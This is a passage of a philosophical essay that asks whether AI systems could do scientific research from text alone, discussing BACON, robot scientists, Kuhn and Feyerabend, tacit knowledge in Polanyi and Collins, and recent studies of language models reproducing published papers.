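Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit the Sun, P. The table below gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years. The distances come from data for a later version of the program, reprinted by Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, and the periods follow from the planets' rates of motion in the same data.

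| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.199 | 11.88 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 0.996 |

D and P rise together, so the first rule gives D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies the two to give D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again and gives (D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P². The values of D³/P² are almost equal, so the third rule gives the proposed law that D³/P² is constant.

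Miller and Banerjee (2025), who rebuilt the program, define "almost equal" in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*. They count a column as constant if every value lies within a chosen fraction of the average. A tolerance of one per cent is enough here.

If D and P can each have any whole-number exponent from −3 to 3, there are only 48 combinations to try, excluding the one in which both exponents are zero. The heuristics reached the right combination in three steps, although they contain nothing about planets.

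BACON also offers a partial answer to Hempel. In data from experiments that mix hot and cold substances, the substances are identified only by names, such as "water" and "mercury". BACON assigns each name a number that makes the equations work: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. These numbers are specific heats, which were not in the data, so a mechanical rule can lead to a law containing a new term. But the new term is only a number that a fixed recipe attaches to a name. BACON has no rule for proposing an unseen substance that is carried from one room to another, as Semmelweis did with cadaveric matter.

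### What people did before the program ran

BACON started with two columns of data, D and P, which a person had chosen for it to compare. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1996 that the program cannot determine which data are relevant, which to relate, or what form of law to look for. Its designers say much the same. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes a version in which the user supplies the variables, their possible values and the forms of equation to consider.

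An experiment with people suggests how much it helps to know that a law exists and where to look for it. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that fourteen people received Kepler's data without being told what the numbers stood for. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Kepler found the law in 1618, after having the necessary data for seventeen years. The volunteers had the advantage of modern algebra, but they also knew there was something to find and which two columns contained it.

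The data were cleaner than a scientist's, too. The first version of BACON worked on three invented planets with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27, which fit Kepler's law exactly. Heeffer points out that another formula fits them just as well:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

For a fourth planet at distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and this formula gives 69. At Mercury's real distance, the formula gives a negative period. Heeffer suspects BACON found Kepler's law rather than this formula because its designers had set up the rules to find that law.

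That suspicion seems too strong. A quadratic formula has three adjustable coefficients, so one can be made to pass through any three planets at different distances, and its success with these three is no evidence for it. Kepler's law, once the exponents are fixed, has only one adjustable constant. A preference for the simpler law can itself be a written rule. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, describe one called minimum message length, which picks the hypothesis H that minimises

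I(H) + I(D | H)

Here D is the data. The first term is the information needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the information needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Someone still has to choose the language for stating hypotheses, and a law that is short in one language may be long in another.

BACON's heuristics also work on other problems. Miller and Banerjee tested their version on 27 noisy data points generated from a form of Ohm's law, which relates the current in a circuit to its resistance. Their version found the right form of equation, while PySR, a modern equation-finding program, found it only when there was no noise. But PySR did better on larger and noisier datasets.

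Heeffer's example of refraction is harder to answer. In the second century, Ptolemy tabulated how light bends on passing from air into water. For angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees in air, his table gives 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees in water. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before, throughout the table. Ancient astronomers commonly built tables with steadily shrinking increments, which appears to be why Ptolemy's numbers are so regular. A program searching them for a pattern would find the table-maker's rule instead of the true law, which concerns the sines of the angles. BACON's designers avoided the problem by telling the program to examine sines. Kepler, working with a similar table by the medieval scholar Witelo, noticed the regular increments and concluded that Witelo had adjusted the figures. BACON's three rules include no such check on the data.

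These objections show that BACON covers only part of discovery, but the other parts could still be methods, and later programs turned some of them into procedures. BACON could not work out the range over which a law holds. Its successor FAHRENHEIT does this by increasing a variable in steps that double in size until the law fails, then repeatedly halving the interval in which the failure must lie. Heeffer thinks that a program can also model Kepler's work on refraction. The program would be given Kepler's general idea that some ratio of lengths in a diagram of the light ray stays constant, rather than discovering it. It would then generate the possible ratios and eliminate those that geometry or observation rules out.

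### Adam and Eve

BACON ran no experiments of its own. Robot scientists, which combine AI software with laboratory machinery, can propose a hypothesis, test it and use the result to choose what to do next. The first two, Adam and Eve, predate GPT-4-style models.

Adam's task was to find out which genes in baker's yeast are responsible for which chemical reactions. Biologists had already classified enzymes, the proteins that speed up such reactions, by number. Gower and colleagues explain that each of Adam's hypotheses paired one gene with one class of enzyme, such as YER152C with 2.6.1.39. A logical model of yeast supplied the background knowledge, and statistical comparisons with genes in other organisms suggested candidates.

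This kind of reasoning is called abduction, which means inferring a particular fact that would explain an observation. If yeast needs sugar to thrive and is thriving in an unknown liquid, one may infer that the liquid contains sugar. That inference can be wrong, and the supposed law that yeast needs sugar is also false, because baker's yeast can grow on ethanol. Induction, by contrast, means inferring general laws. A recent system for Eve uses a form of induction that states its results in logic.

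The designers of such a machine have to write down assumptions that a laboratory normally leaves unstated. They must specify which conditions an experiment will hold constant and which they regard as irrelevant, such as using different glass flasks of the same brand and model. Adam is good evidence for P1 within a narrow field because it carried out whole cycles of research by following procedures that people had made explicit. No part of it had to learn a method from scientific prose.

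People had still chosen the question and the form of the answer. Gower and colleagues attribute Adam's success partly to its designers' decision to leave out many facts about yeast. A larger theory would have been harder to reason with and might have suggested hypotheses that the robot could not test. Deciding what to leave out was a part of the research that Adam had no procedure for.

### Worked examples and broken rules

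Thomas Kuhn's account of science suggests why such choices are hard to reduce to rules. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science", in which a community shares a paradigm that defines its puzzles and the acceptable ways to solve them. Exemplars, the solved problems from which newcomers learn, are an important part of a paradigm.

One of Kuhn's illustrations is Newton's second law, f = ma. For a freely falling body it becomes mg = m·d²s/dt², and for a pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml·d²θ/dt². A student who has memorised the law may still not know which version suits a new problem. Kuhn thought students learn this by working through examples until they can see one situation as like another, without needing a separate rule for applying the law.

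This complicates P1 but doesn't much weaken the argument from text. Many exemplars are themselves text, like Baldwin's strawberry trial, and textbooks used as training data contain huge numbers of them. But Kuhn's exemplars also include laboratory exercises, and Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins have argued that some of what people learn in the laboratory is never written down.

Choosing between theories is also difficult. Kuhn held that scientists share values such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that two scientists who rank these values identically may still honestly disagree about which theory is better. For example, Copernicus's astronomy had a simpler mathematical form than Ptolemy's, but predictions took about as many calculations in either system, so whether it is simpler depends on which kind of simplicity one means.

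Normal science fits P1 well, since a paradigm supplies both puzzles and methods, but revolutions fit it less well. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley obtained oxygen by heating solids but did not recognise it as a new sort of gas. Antoine Lavoisier's theory of 1777 made oxygen central to combustion, though it wrongly treated the gas as a compound containing a "principle of acidity". Priestley already had a good method for making the gas, but chemists still had to change their idea of what it was. When such ideas change, the standards for judging theories can change too. A model trained on the chemistry of 1770 would have learned that period's methods and standards, and would have needed some way to revise them.

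Paul Feyerabend went further than Kuhn. He argued from historical cases that any fixed rule of method would have held science back at some point, and that scientists have often gained by breaking the rules. Galileo, for instance, relied on rhetoric as well as evidence. Feyerabend concluded that "anything goes" is the only rule that would never get in the way.

Popper at first condemned ad hoc hypotheses, which people add to a theory only to save it from a failed prediction. But astronomers had saved Newton's theory in a similar way. When Uranus strayed from the path the theory predicted, they supposed that there was another planet further out, looked for it, and found Neptune. Popper later accepted that such rescues can be an important part of science.

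Astronomers tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also deviated slightly from Newton's predictions. They searched for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which they called Vulcan, but there was none. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the deviation. Breaking the rule was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury, and astronomers had no further rule for telling the two cases apart in advance. If someone proposed one, Feyerabend could ask when to break that rule as well. The series of rules must end either in a rule without exceptions, which Feyerabend denies exists, or in a judgement that doesn't come from a rule.

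Science still has a repertoire of methods despite these objections. A t test is still a method even if a grower is sometimes right to ignore its result, and Feyerabend's cases are full of people calculating, observing and comparing. But the objections do refute a strong reading of P1, on which research consists of methods plus a master method for selecting them. On a weaker reading, research consists of applying and combining methods, and some of the choices among them may follow no rule that anyone can state. The weaker reading is more plausible, but it makes P4 harder to establish, because a model then has to make those choices well without instructions.

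### Learning choices that nobody has stated

People may be unable to write out a recipe for research, but an AI system might still be able to do research, since human scientists manage without a recipe. They develop a sense of which problems are promising and which anomalies to ignore, largely by seeing many cases. A neural network trained on many cases might develop useful rules of thumb in the same way, even if neither the scientists nor the network's developers could say what those rules are.

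Gower and colleagues consider how a machine might acquire Kuhn's values. Designers of a robot scientist can write some of them into its software, for instance by penalising complicated models. A language model may instead pick them up implicitly from human writing. Gower and colleagues warn that this is risky, because people know little about how these models were trained and cannot properly question them about the values they absorbed.

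The cases in the literature are also a biased sample. Kepler recorded his failures in detail, including eleven hypotheses about refraction that did not work, but Descartes, who published the correct law, concealed how he had found it. If most scientists write more like Descartes, a model's training text will contain many successful choices and few abandoned alternatives. The model would then have fewer examples from which to learn when a rule is worth breaking. Tests of models' research judgement can show how seriously this limits them.

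In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) argues for a closer connection between language models and scientific method, namely that the models learn by variational induction, a method of finding out what makes a difference. Suppose a passage describes a field trial and stops just before the result. If changing an earlier word, such as "nitrogen", alters what is likely to come next, that word is a difference maker. If replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" does not, the day is an indifference maker. Given enough text from varied contexts, training can distinguish the two. Pietsch describes the trained model as a vast collection of probabilistic laws, each linking a combination of earlier tokens to probabilities for the next.

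According to Pietsch, the same logic underlies the experimental method, in which researchers vary one circumstance at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Mill's methods rest on much the same idea. Pietsch adds that language models generalise without starting from any hypothesis about language. If so, Hempel's case against induction without hypotheses needs qualifying, because such induction can work when someone has already collected the data in a suitable form. People also don't write the network's internal representations in advance, whereas they did write BACON's rules for forming new terms. This weakens the claim that a computer can use only the concepts it was given, although an internal representation that helps to predict text need not be a useful scientific concept.

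But a language model learns from variation in text. It can learn what difference the word "nitrogen" makes to the rest of a report, which matches the effect of nitrogen on soybeans only as far as the reports are accurate and complete. To find the effect of a treatment that nobody has tried, someone still has to vary the treatment itself. And even if training follows the logic of experiments, the trained model may be poor at designing one, just as a person whose brain constantly learns from differences may never think of leaving half the strips untreated.

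## Knowledge that scientists use but do not write down

Nafziger tells the soybean grower to use the most uniform part of the field. A grower who has worked that field for twenty years may know that one corner stays wet in spring, although no yield map shows it and nobody has written it down. If research depends heavily on knowledge like this, P2 is false, because text would not describe methods fully enough for a competent reader to carry them out.

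### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory equivalent, in which an experienced researcher notices that a result is too clean or a curve has the wrong shape but can't fully explain how they can tell.

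Machines can acquire some knowledge that nobody has written down. Software trained on photographs, for example, recognises faces even though nobody has stated a rule for doing so. Whether a language model can learn a skill in this way depends on whether its training text contains examples of that skill.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that written rules alone could never be enough for someone to act intelligently. People can apply a rule well or badly, so if acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, they would need a second rule to apply the first one intelligently, a third to apply the second, and so on without end, and they would never act.

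Lewis Carroll had told a similar story in 1895, about a tortoise who accepts Achilles' premises but won't draw the conclusion. Baldwin's strawberry grower could likewise accept that the average difference is 15, that the threshold is 13.67, and that a difference above the threshold supports a conclusion, yet conclude nothing. If Baldwin added a rule that anyone who accepts these statements should draw the conclusion, the grower could accept that rule too and still not draw it.

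P2 is compatible with Ryle's regress because it only requires text to be enough for a competent reader. The regress challenges P3, since the model has to become a reader that can act on a rule without looking up another. Training can produce such a reader because it changes the network's weights and doesn't just add to a list of rules. The model in Schuurmans's experiment applied "if … then" statements after seeing a few worked examples, though it became unreliable when the statements included "else".

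Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, went further in *The TEA Set* (1974), arguing that all knowledge, however abstract, rests partly on tacit rules. To solve an equation, one has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something else, and that x in one equation need not equal x in the next. An attempt to list all such rules becomes a list of every past use of x, and Collins thought such a list could not guide future uses. Language models are evidence against this last claim, because they learn from a very long list of past uses and can use x correctly in equations that nobody has written before.

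### The laser that would not lase

Collins's main evidence came from physicists who were trying to copy a new laser. In the late 1960s, many laboratories wanted to get more power from gas lasers by running them at higher pressure, but this tends to make the electric current through the gas collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the current across the laser in pulses too short for an arc to build up. It had this "TEA laser" working early in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make a simple version in a few days.

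The case suited Collins because he could clearly tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its copy of the laser worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he recalls that the journals contained very good information about how to build the laser, but that everyone who relied on written articles built something that looked like a laser and produced no beam.

A capacitor about the size of a car battery supplied the laser's pulse of current. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead from it to the top electrode. But a long lead has a high inductance, so it strongly resists the rapid changes in current that the laser needed. Physicists who had visited a working laboratory copied the setup they saw there, with the capacitor mounted upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short,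 so their laser had a chance of working even if they didn't know why the lead's length mattered.

The published circuit diagram was correct but did not specify the length of the lead, and at first many builders did not realise that the length mattered. Today both people and language models can read the explanation. The case shows that P2 was false of this method in the early 1970s, but not that the method was impossible to describe.

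Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, but about twenty years passed before anyone in the West could repeat their measurements. Collins attributed at least part of the delay to unwritten know-how and suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would help.

### What keeps knowledge unwritten

In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

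Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, assuming that their readers already know it, or unaware that it matters. The length of the laser's lead is an example.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. A technician who squirts liquid over a layer of cells to loosen them learns by feel how hard to squeeze, and a beginner can't get this skill from the word "gently" in a protocol. Engineers could perhaps measure the forces and build a robot to reproduce them, but a person could not learn the skill by reading the measurements.

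Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins regards individuals as parasites on knowledge located in society. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare a salute with a greeting. A machine can copy a salute because the movement is always the same, but a greeting that is friendly in one setting may seem hostile or mad in another. Their extended laboratory example is specialists' shared sense of which new claims to take seriously.

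### A paper that physicists chose to ignore

Collins sent a paper to a small group of physicists who study gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. In it, a physics professor attacked the ability of the usual detectors to find these waves. Collins asked the physicists whether they would follow the paper up. They all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further, although one praised the figures and said that the author knew how to write a scientific paper.

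Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for this, seven from the physicists' answers and one from Collins's own knowledge of how scientists learn. The physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere. They had never heard of the journal or the author, or come across similar work by the author, who had few scientific accomplishments on record. The journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle of people. Something was wrong with the style, and the paper resembled many earlier attacks on relativity, and the field no longer took such attacks seriously.

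Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small groups of experts. Language models learn from what physicists write, so they miss the conversations in which a field forms its first opinions. A model might still reach the same conclusion because fringe ideas are rare in respectable journals. But a model that judged ideas by how common they were would reject every radical innovation, which the physicists did not do. One of them mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. The field had also considered physicist Joe Weber's claim that a different kind of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed.

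This is a serious challenge to P2, because it concerns knowledge that scientists need at the frontier and may not write down until the field has moved on. However, Collins and Thorne infer the models' weakness from what models can read, and they did not ask any model to judge the paper. There is also written evidence for several of the eight reasons. A model with a search tool can look up an author's publications, check which journals the field cites and count how often a group of authors cite one another. It would still lack the physicists' feel for style and their sense of which unorthodox ideas were worth spending time on, but the written evidence might have been enough to judge this particular paper.

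In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining box. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players were survivors of an apocalypse, and every model recommended switching. They put the same question to 14 people and discarded four replies as unsuitable. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

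Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down answers for them to absorb, and that models fail when a question is really new. The puzzle is weak evidence for this. Switching is the right answer for a contestant who wants the car, so the models reasoned correctly but missed a hint about what the contestant wanted. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's work on prime gaps, since no text contained the new bound. Collins and Thorne accept that computers can contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which experts agree so completely on procedures that progress means solving set puzzles. This part of mathematics may count as hypernormal, but then the category includes some very original work.

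A model could in principle join the experts' conversations. Collins and Thorne think that the technology for speech is nearly good enough, but that a model would need a structured education like a scientist's. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that informed their judgements. He and Thorne also warn against training models on speech from everywhere. Expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from all speech alike would have no such limit on whom it learned from.

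### What journals leave out

Models also lack some knowledge simply because it was never published or because their developers could not obtain the publications. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The visible part is formal publications, and one database lists about 170 million of them. Just below the surface are laboratory notebooks, technical manuals and internal reports, and below those is what scientists only remember. Not all of the publications are available for training. About 35 per cent of those in the database are open access, and the share rises to a little under half when papers from publishers with public deals with AI companies are included. This estimate leaves out copies of paywalled papers that circulate online. A method that is in print but behind a paywall is no exception to P2, since the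 description exists, but a model can't learn from a description that its developers could not obtain.

Papers also seldom record failures. Bisht and colleagues attribute this partly to journals' preference for positive results. In their example, several groups working on solid electrolytes for batteries may have abandoned the same family of materials without anyone publishing a negative result. Someone who has only read the literature might well propose that family again.

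Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment on making new vanadium selenite compounds. A machine learning model trained on previously unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions for the synthesis than experienced chemists did. This supports their claim that failures contain valuable information. It also shows that chemists had already written down some of this information, because the model learned from their unpublished records.

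They also cite a 2025 study of language models in simulated research. The models could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues blame training text that leaves out failures. The models may have had other weaknesses, though, and Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest an experiment that could help test this explanation. Developers would train one model only on a field's successes and another on both its successes and failures, then give both models the same test.

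Published successes can be hard to follow too. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published from 2010 to 2012. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that the team could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the original paper alone. They graded how much each description left unclear:

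| Clarification needed from the original authors | Experiments |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A little | 17 |
| Some | 77 |
| Moderate | 60 |
| Strong | 29 |
| Extreme | 10 |

For one of the 17 clearest experiments, the missing details included catalogue numbers for materials and the density of the cells at one stage. For one of the ten least clear, the original paper left out how many cells to inject into each mouse and exactly when to take the measurements. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41 per cent of the experiments, and were no help at all or did not reply for 32 per cent.

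Most of these gaps are relational, because a number or a sentence would fill them. For an experiment on the tissue around tumours, the original authors supplied stock numbers for the mouse strains, the age of the mice, injection details and a full microscopy protocol. For an experiment on prostate tumours, the replication team found no detailed instructions for growing or harvesting the tumours, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard approach.

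These two cases suggest why repeating an experiment can require more information than doing a new one. General knowledge of biology won't reveal which of several suitable mouse strains the original team ordered, but a scientist with a new question can use any of them. The zero in the table therefore overstates the problem for P2, which is about methods, not records of what a particular team did.

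The next stage of the project is harder to reconcile with P2. The team wrote detailed protocols, with the original authors' help where they could get it, and reviewers approved them before the experiments began. Even so, 67 per cent of the protocols needed changes during the work, and the team could make only 41 per cent of those changes. They completed 50 of the 193 experiments. Even text that experts had expanded and checked was often not enough without someone at the bench to adapt it.

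### Tacit knowledge inside a model

A scientist may have learned a rule without being able to state it, and the same could be true of a language model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. By this definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if it doesn't store the rule as a statement but contains something that corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour.

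Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. When several inputs require the same piece of knowledge, a common internal cause must produce the answers. Those inputs must also share a feature that activates the common cause. A network that had memorised a separate answer to every question about the Eiffel Tower would not meet these conditions, even if all its answers were right.

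Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by changing something inside a network and seeing which answers change. Budding relies on such an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it would place landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower in new locations. The edits usually carried over to differently worded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if the answers had a common cause.

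Davies thought that networks of this type could not meet the condition about a shared feature, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes the condition, requiring only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. She calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected other facts. Later researchers found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so it is uncertain where the common cause is.

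Budding uses "tacit" to describe how a model holds knowledge, whereas Polanyi and Collins use it to describe what people leave unsaid. A model that has read the Eiffel Tower's location thousands of times can still know it tacitly in Davies's sense. If Budding is right, a network can know rules that it doesn't store as sentences, which supports P3. But her argument gives no reason to think a model trained in 1971 would have known to keep the laser's lead short.

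Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, come closer to Collins's problem by testing whether a model could work out experts' unstated rules from examples of their work. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short conversations in which a child made a math mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

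They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to other children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews, they scored 0.43 points below the experts. With GPT-4o's guide, they scored 0.09 points above, but this difference was not statistically significant.

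GPT-4o's guide included something that the experts had left out or played down, but it was mostly a matter of tone. The guide's second step was to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies by novices who used it began with a phrase like "Good try". Their replies were rated more caring than those of novices with the interview guide, but not significantly more useful. A model gave these ratings, which are an imperfect measure, though experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in a broadly similar order.

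Cho and colleagues could run this study because this kind of tutoring consists of written replies. The original conversations contained only novice tutors' replies, but earlier researchers had asked experts how they would have responded to the same mistakes. A model could look for unstated rules in code, electronic notebooks or instrument logs in the same way, but not in work that leaves no record.

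### Filling the gaps in papers

Reproducing published work is a direct test of whether a model can recover what authors leave out. In April 2025, OpenAI released PaperBench, which asked AI systems to reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing the code from scratch. The best system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On a subset of three papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced those systems, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design still matters for P2 because the systems received clarifications with each paper, which deliberately removed some of the gaps that a reader would normally face.

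Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, made the gaps their subject. Their system, PaperRepro, also writes code for machine learning papers. They tested it on 40 recent papers about recommender systems, about data that change over time, and about networks of linked items. They borrowed Collins's three terms but defined them by what the system needs in order to settle a detail that the paper leaves open:

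- A detail is relational if code from the papers it cites settles it.
- It is somatic if the system has to run its own code and see what happens.
- It is collective if the system has to compare many papers from the same field.

The system first chooses the most relevant cited papers and reuses or adapts their code. It then runs the result and uses the error messages and scores to repair it. Finally, it consults a collection of common practices, such as typical settings, that it compiled by reproducing other papers in the field.

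Li and colleagues measured success by the performance gap between the reproduced code and the original code, as a percentage of the larger figure. Code that did not run counted as a gap of 100 per cent. The average gap was 10.0 per cent for PaperRepro, about 34.7 per cent for the best existing system, and about 80 per cent for a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. All three used Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences came from the scaffold.

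To see how much each part contributed, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Kind of gap it was meant to fill | Average gap, recommender systems | Average gap, data over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Detailed analysis of cited code | Relational | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Collection of common practices | Collective | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Running and repairing the code | Somatic | 49.6% | 52.3% |

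Being able to try things out mattered most, which gives the argument some support because a model with a code interpreter can do this easily. But debugging does not involve a body, so it is not somatic in Collins's sense. The "collective" practices are conventions that the system could find in existing code, not opinions that experts share only in conversation. Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge as whatever the paper leaves open but their full set of resources can settle, so their definition excludes any knowledge that cannot be recovered.

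When PaperRepro repairs its code, it compares its results with the published ones and keeps revising until they match closely or its budget runs out. A researcher with a new question has no published result to aim for. A system can also get the right number by making the wrong choices.

In an astronomy study, *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave published papers to a team of AI agents that read, planned, wrote code and checked one another's work. The researchers used at least two leading models, which they do not name, for every analysis. One of the papers, from 2022, was about old stars near the centre of our galaxy. Every run confirmed its main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre. But the agents could not match its figure for how widely these stars are spread, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years).

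The paper did not specify which stars to include, whether to leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, or whether to correct a known bias in the telescope's measurements. With three options for the stars and two for each of the other choices, there were 12 possible analyses. Wang and colleagues fixed all twelve in advance and did not use the published figure to choose between them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one analysis gave about 2.70.

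The correction in that analysis was small but important. Astronomers can calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A measured parallax of 0.10 puts a star at 10 kiloparsecs. Adding a correction of 0.02 raises the parallax to 0.12 and reduces the distance to about 8.3 kiloparsecs.

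The original paper stated this correction, and the agents had read it. But they did not connect it to the later calculation until the twelve results showed how much difference it made. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection at once. The agents missed it partly because the paper did not spell out where the correction applied, and partly because the models lacked the background that would have made this obvious.

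Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. In 11 of them, they found at least one ambiguity that would force a reader to make a choice without guidance when reproducing the published number from the public data. Examples include missing software settings and an unstated number of bins for sorting the data. A human expert reviewed these findings, but some may reflect errors in extracting the text or missing supplementary files. A paper's conclusion can still be right despite an ambiguity. In the study of old stars, the main finding held up even though the exact figure depended on choices that the paper left open.

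### Which gaps count against P2

Relational gaps mostly add to the work of satisfying P2. The missing facts are usually short, and a researcher can get them by asking, by reading related work or by trial and error. The amount of work varies greatly between fields. PaperRepro could test a guess by running some code, whereas the cancer biologists depended on authors who often did not reply. New relational gaps also keep appearing because scientists discover useful tricks before anyone describes them, so P2 is least reliable for the newest methods.

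But scientists can sometimes succeed without a written account of the method, even at the frontier of research. A Canadian laboratory built the first TEA laser with no article about TEA lasers to read and no working one to visit. Its physicists had general training, equipment and the chance to try again when something failed. A model in the same position would also need a way to try things, so the argument depends more heavily on P5.

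Missing information about unpublished failures also mainly slows a model down. The model may try approaches that others have already abandoned, but it can test them and find that they don't work. In a field where each attempt takes months, the delay could be prohibitive.

Somatic knowledge is an exception to P2 wherever a method depends on manual skill, because reading cannot teach that skill. The argument then holds only if a skilled person or a suitable robot does that part of the work. This exception matters a great deal for work with living cells but hardly at all for a statistical analysis.

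Collective knowledge weakens P2 most when scientists have to judge claims that their field still disputes. Publications eventually record many of these judgements, and a model can learn them then. Until then, it has to rely on written traces of the discussion or take part in it. The astronomy study suggests that a model can miss a connection that specialists take for granted even when the text it is given states the relevant fact, and better access would not fix that.

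P2 is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that text describes most methods well enough for a competent reader who can also ask questions, try things out and get help from skilled people. A model that had read every farming bulletin would still not know about the wet corner of the soybean field, but it could ask the grower before marking out the strips.

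## Carrying out a procedure from its description

P3 is the claim that a language model can learn from text to carry out a method. People who say that a model "knows" a method, such as the paired t test, may mean different things. They may mean that it can state the steps when asked what the test is, that it can follow the steps when given Baldwin's guide and the twelve soybean yields, or that it can run the test without being told to use it when given only the yields and asked whether nitrogen worked.

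The argument depends on models being able to use a method unprompted, because nobody can paste every method into the context before knowing which one a problem requires. Stating a method is poor evidence that a model can do this, since models that could recite the rule for long multiplication still got the products wrong. Following a method given in context is a good test of execution, because a missing description can't explain a failure.

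### How training text could teach a procedure

A model could answer questions about slopes or t tests by recalling similar questions and their answers. This would not work for new yield measurements, which need a procedure that works on any numbers. To find out whether models recall answers or use such a procedure, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each training document contributed to a model's answers.

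The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That is far too expensive for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues approximated the effect of a document x as

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on x, H describes how the total training error curves around θ, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if x counted slightly more in training, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in f. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

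They then studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that needed simple mathematics, such as the slope of a line through two points.

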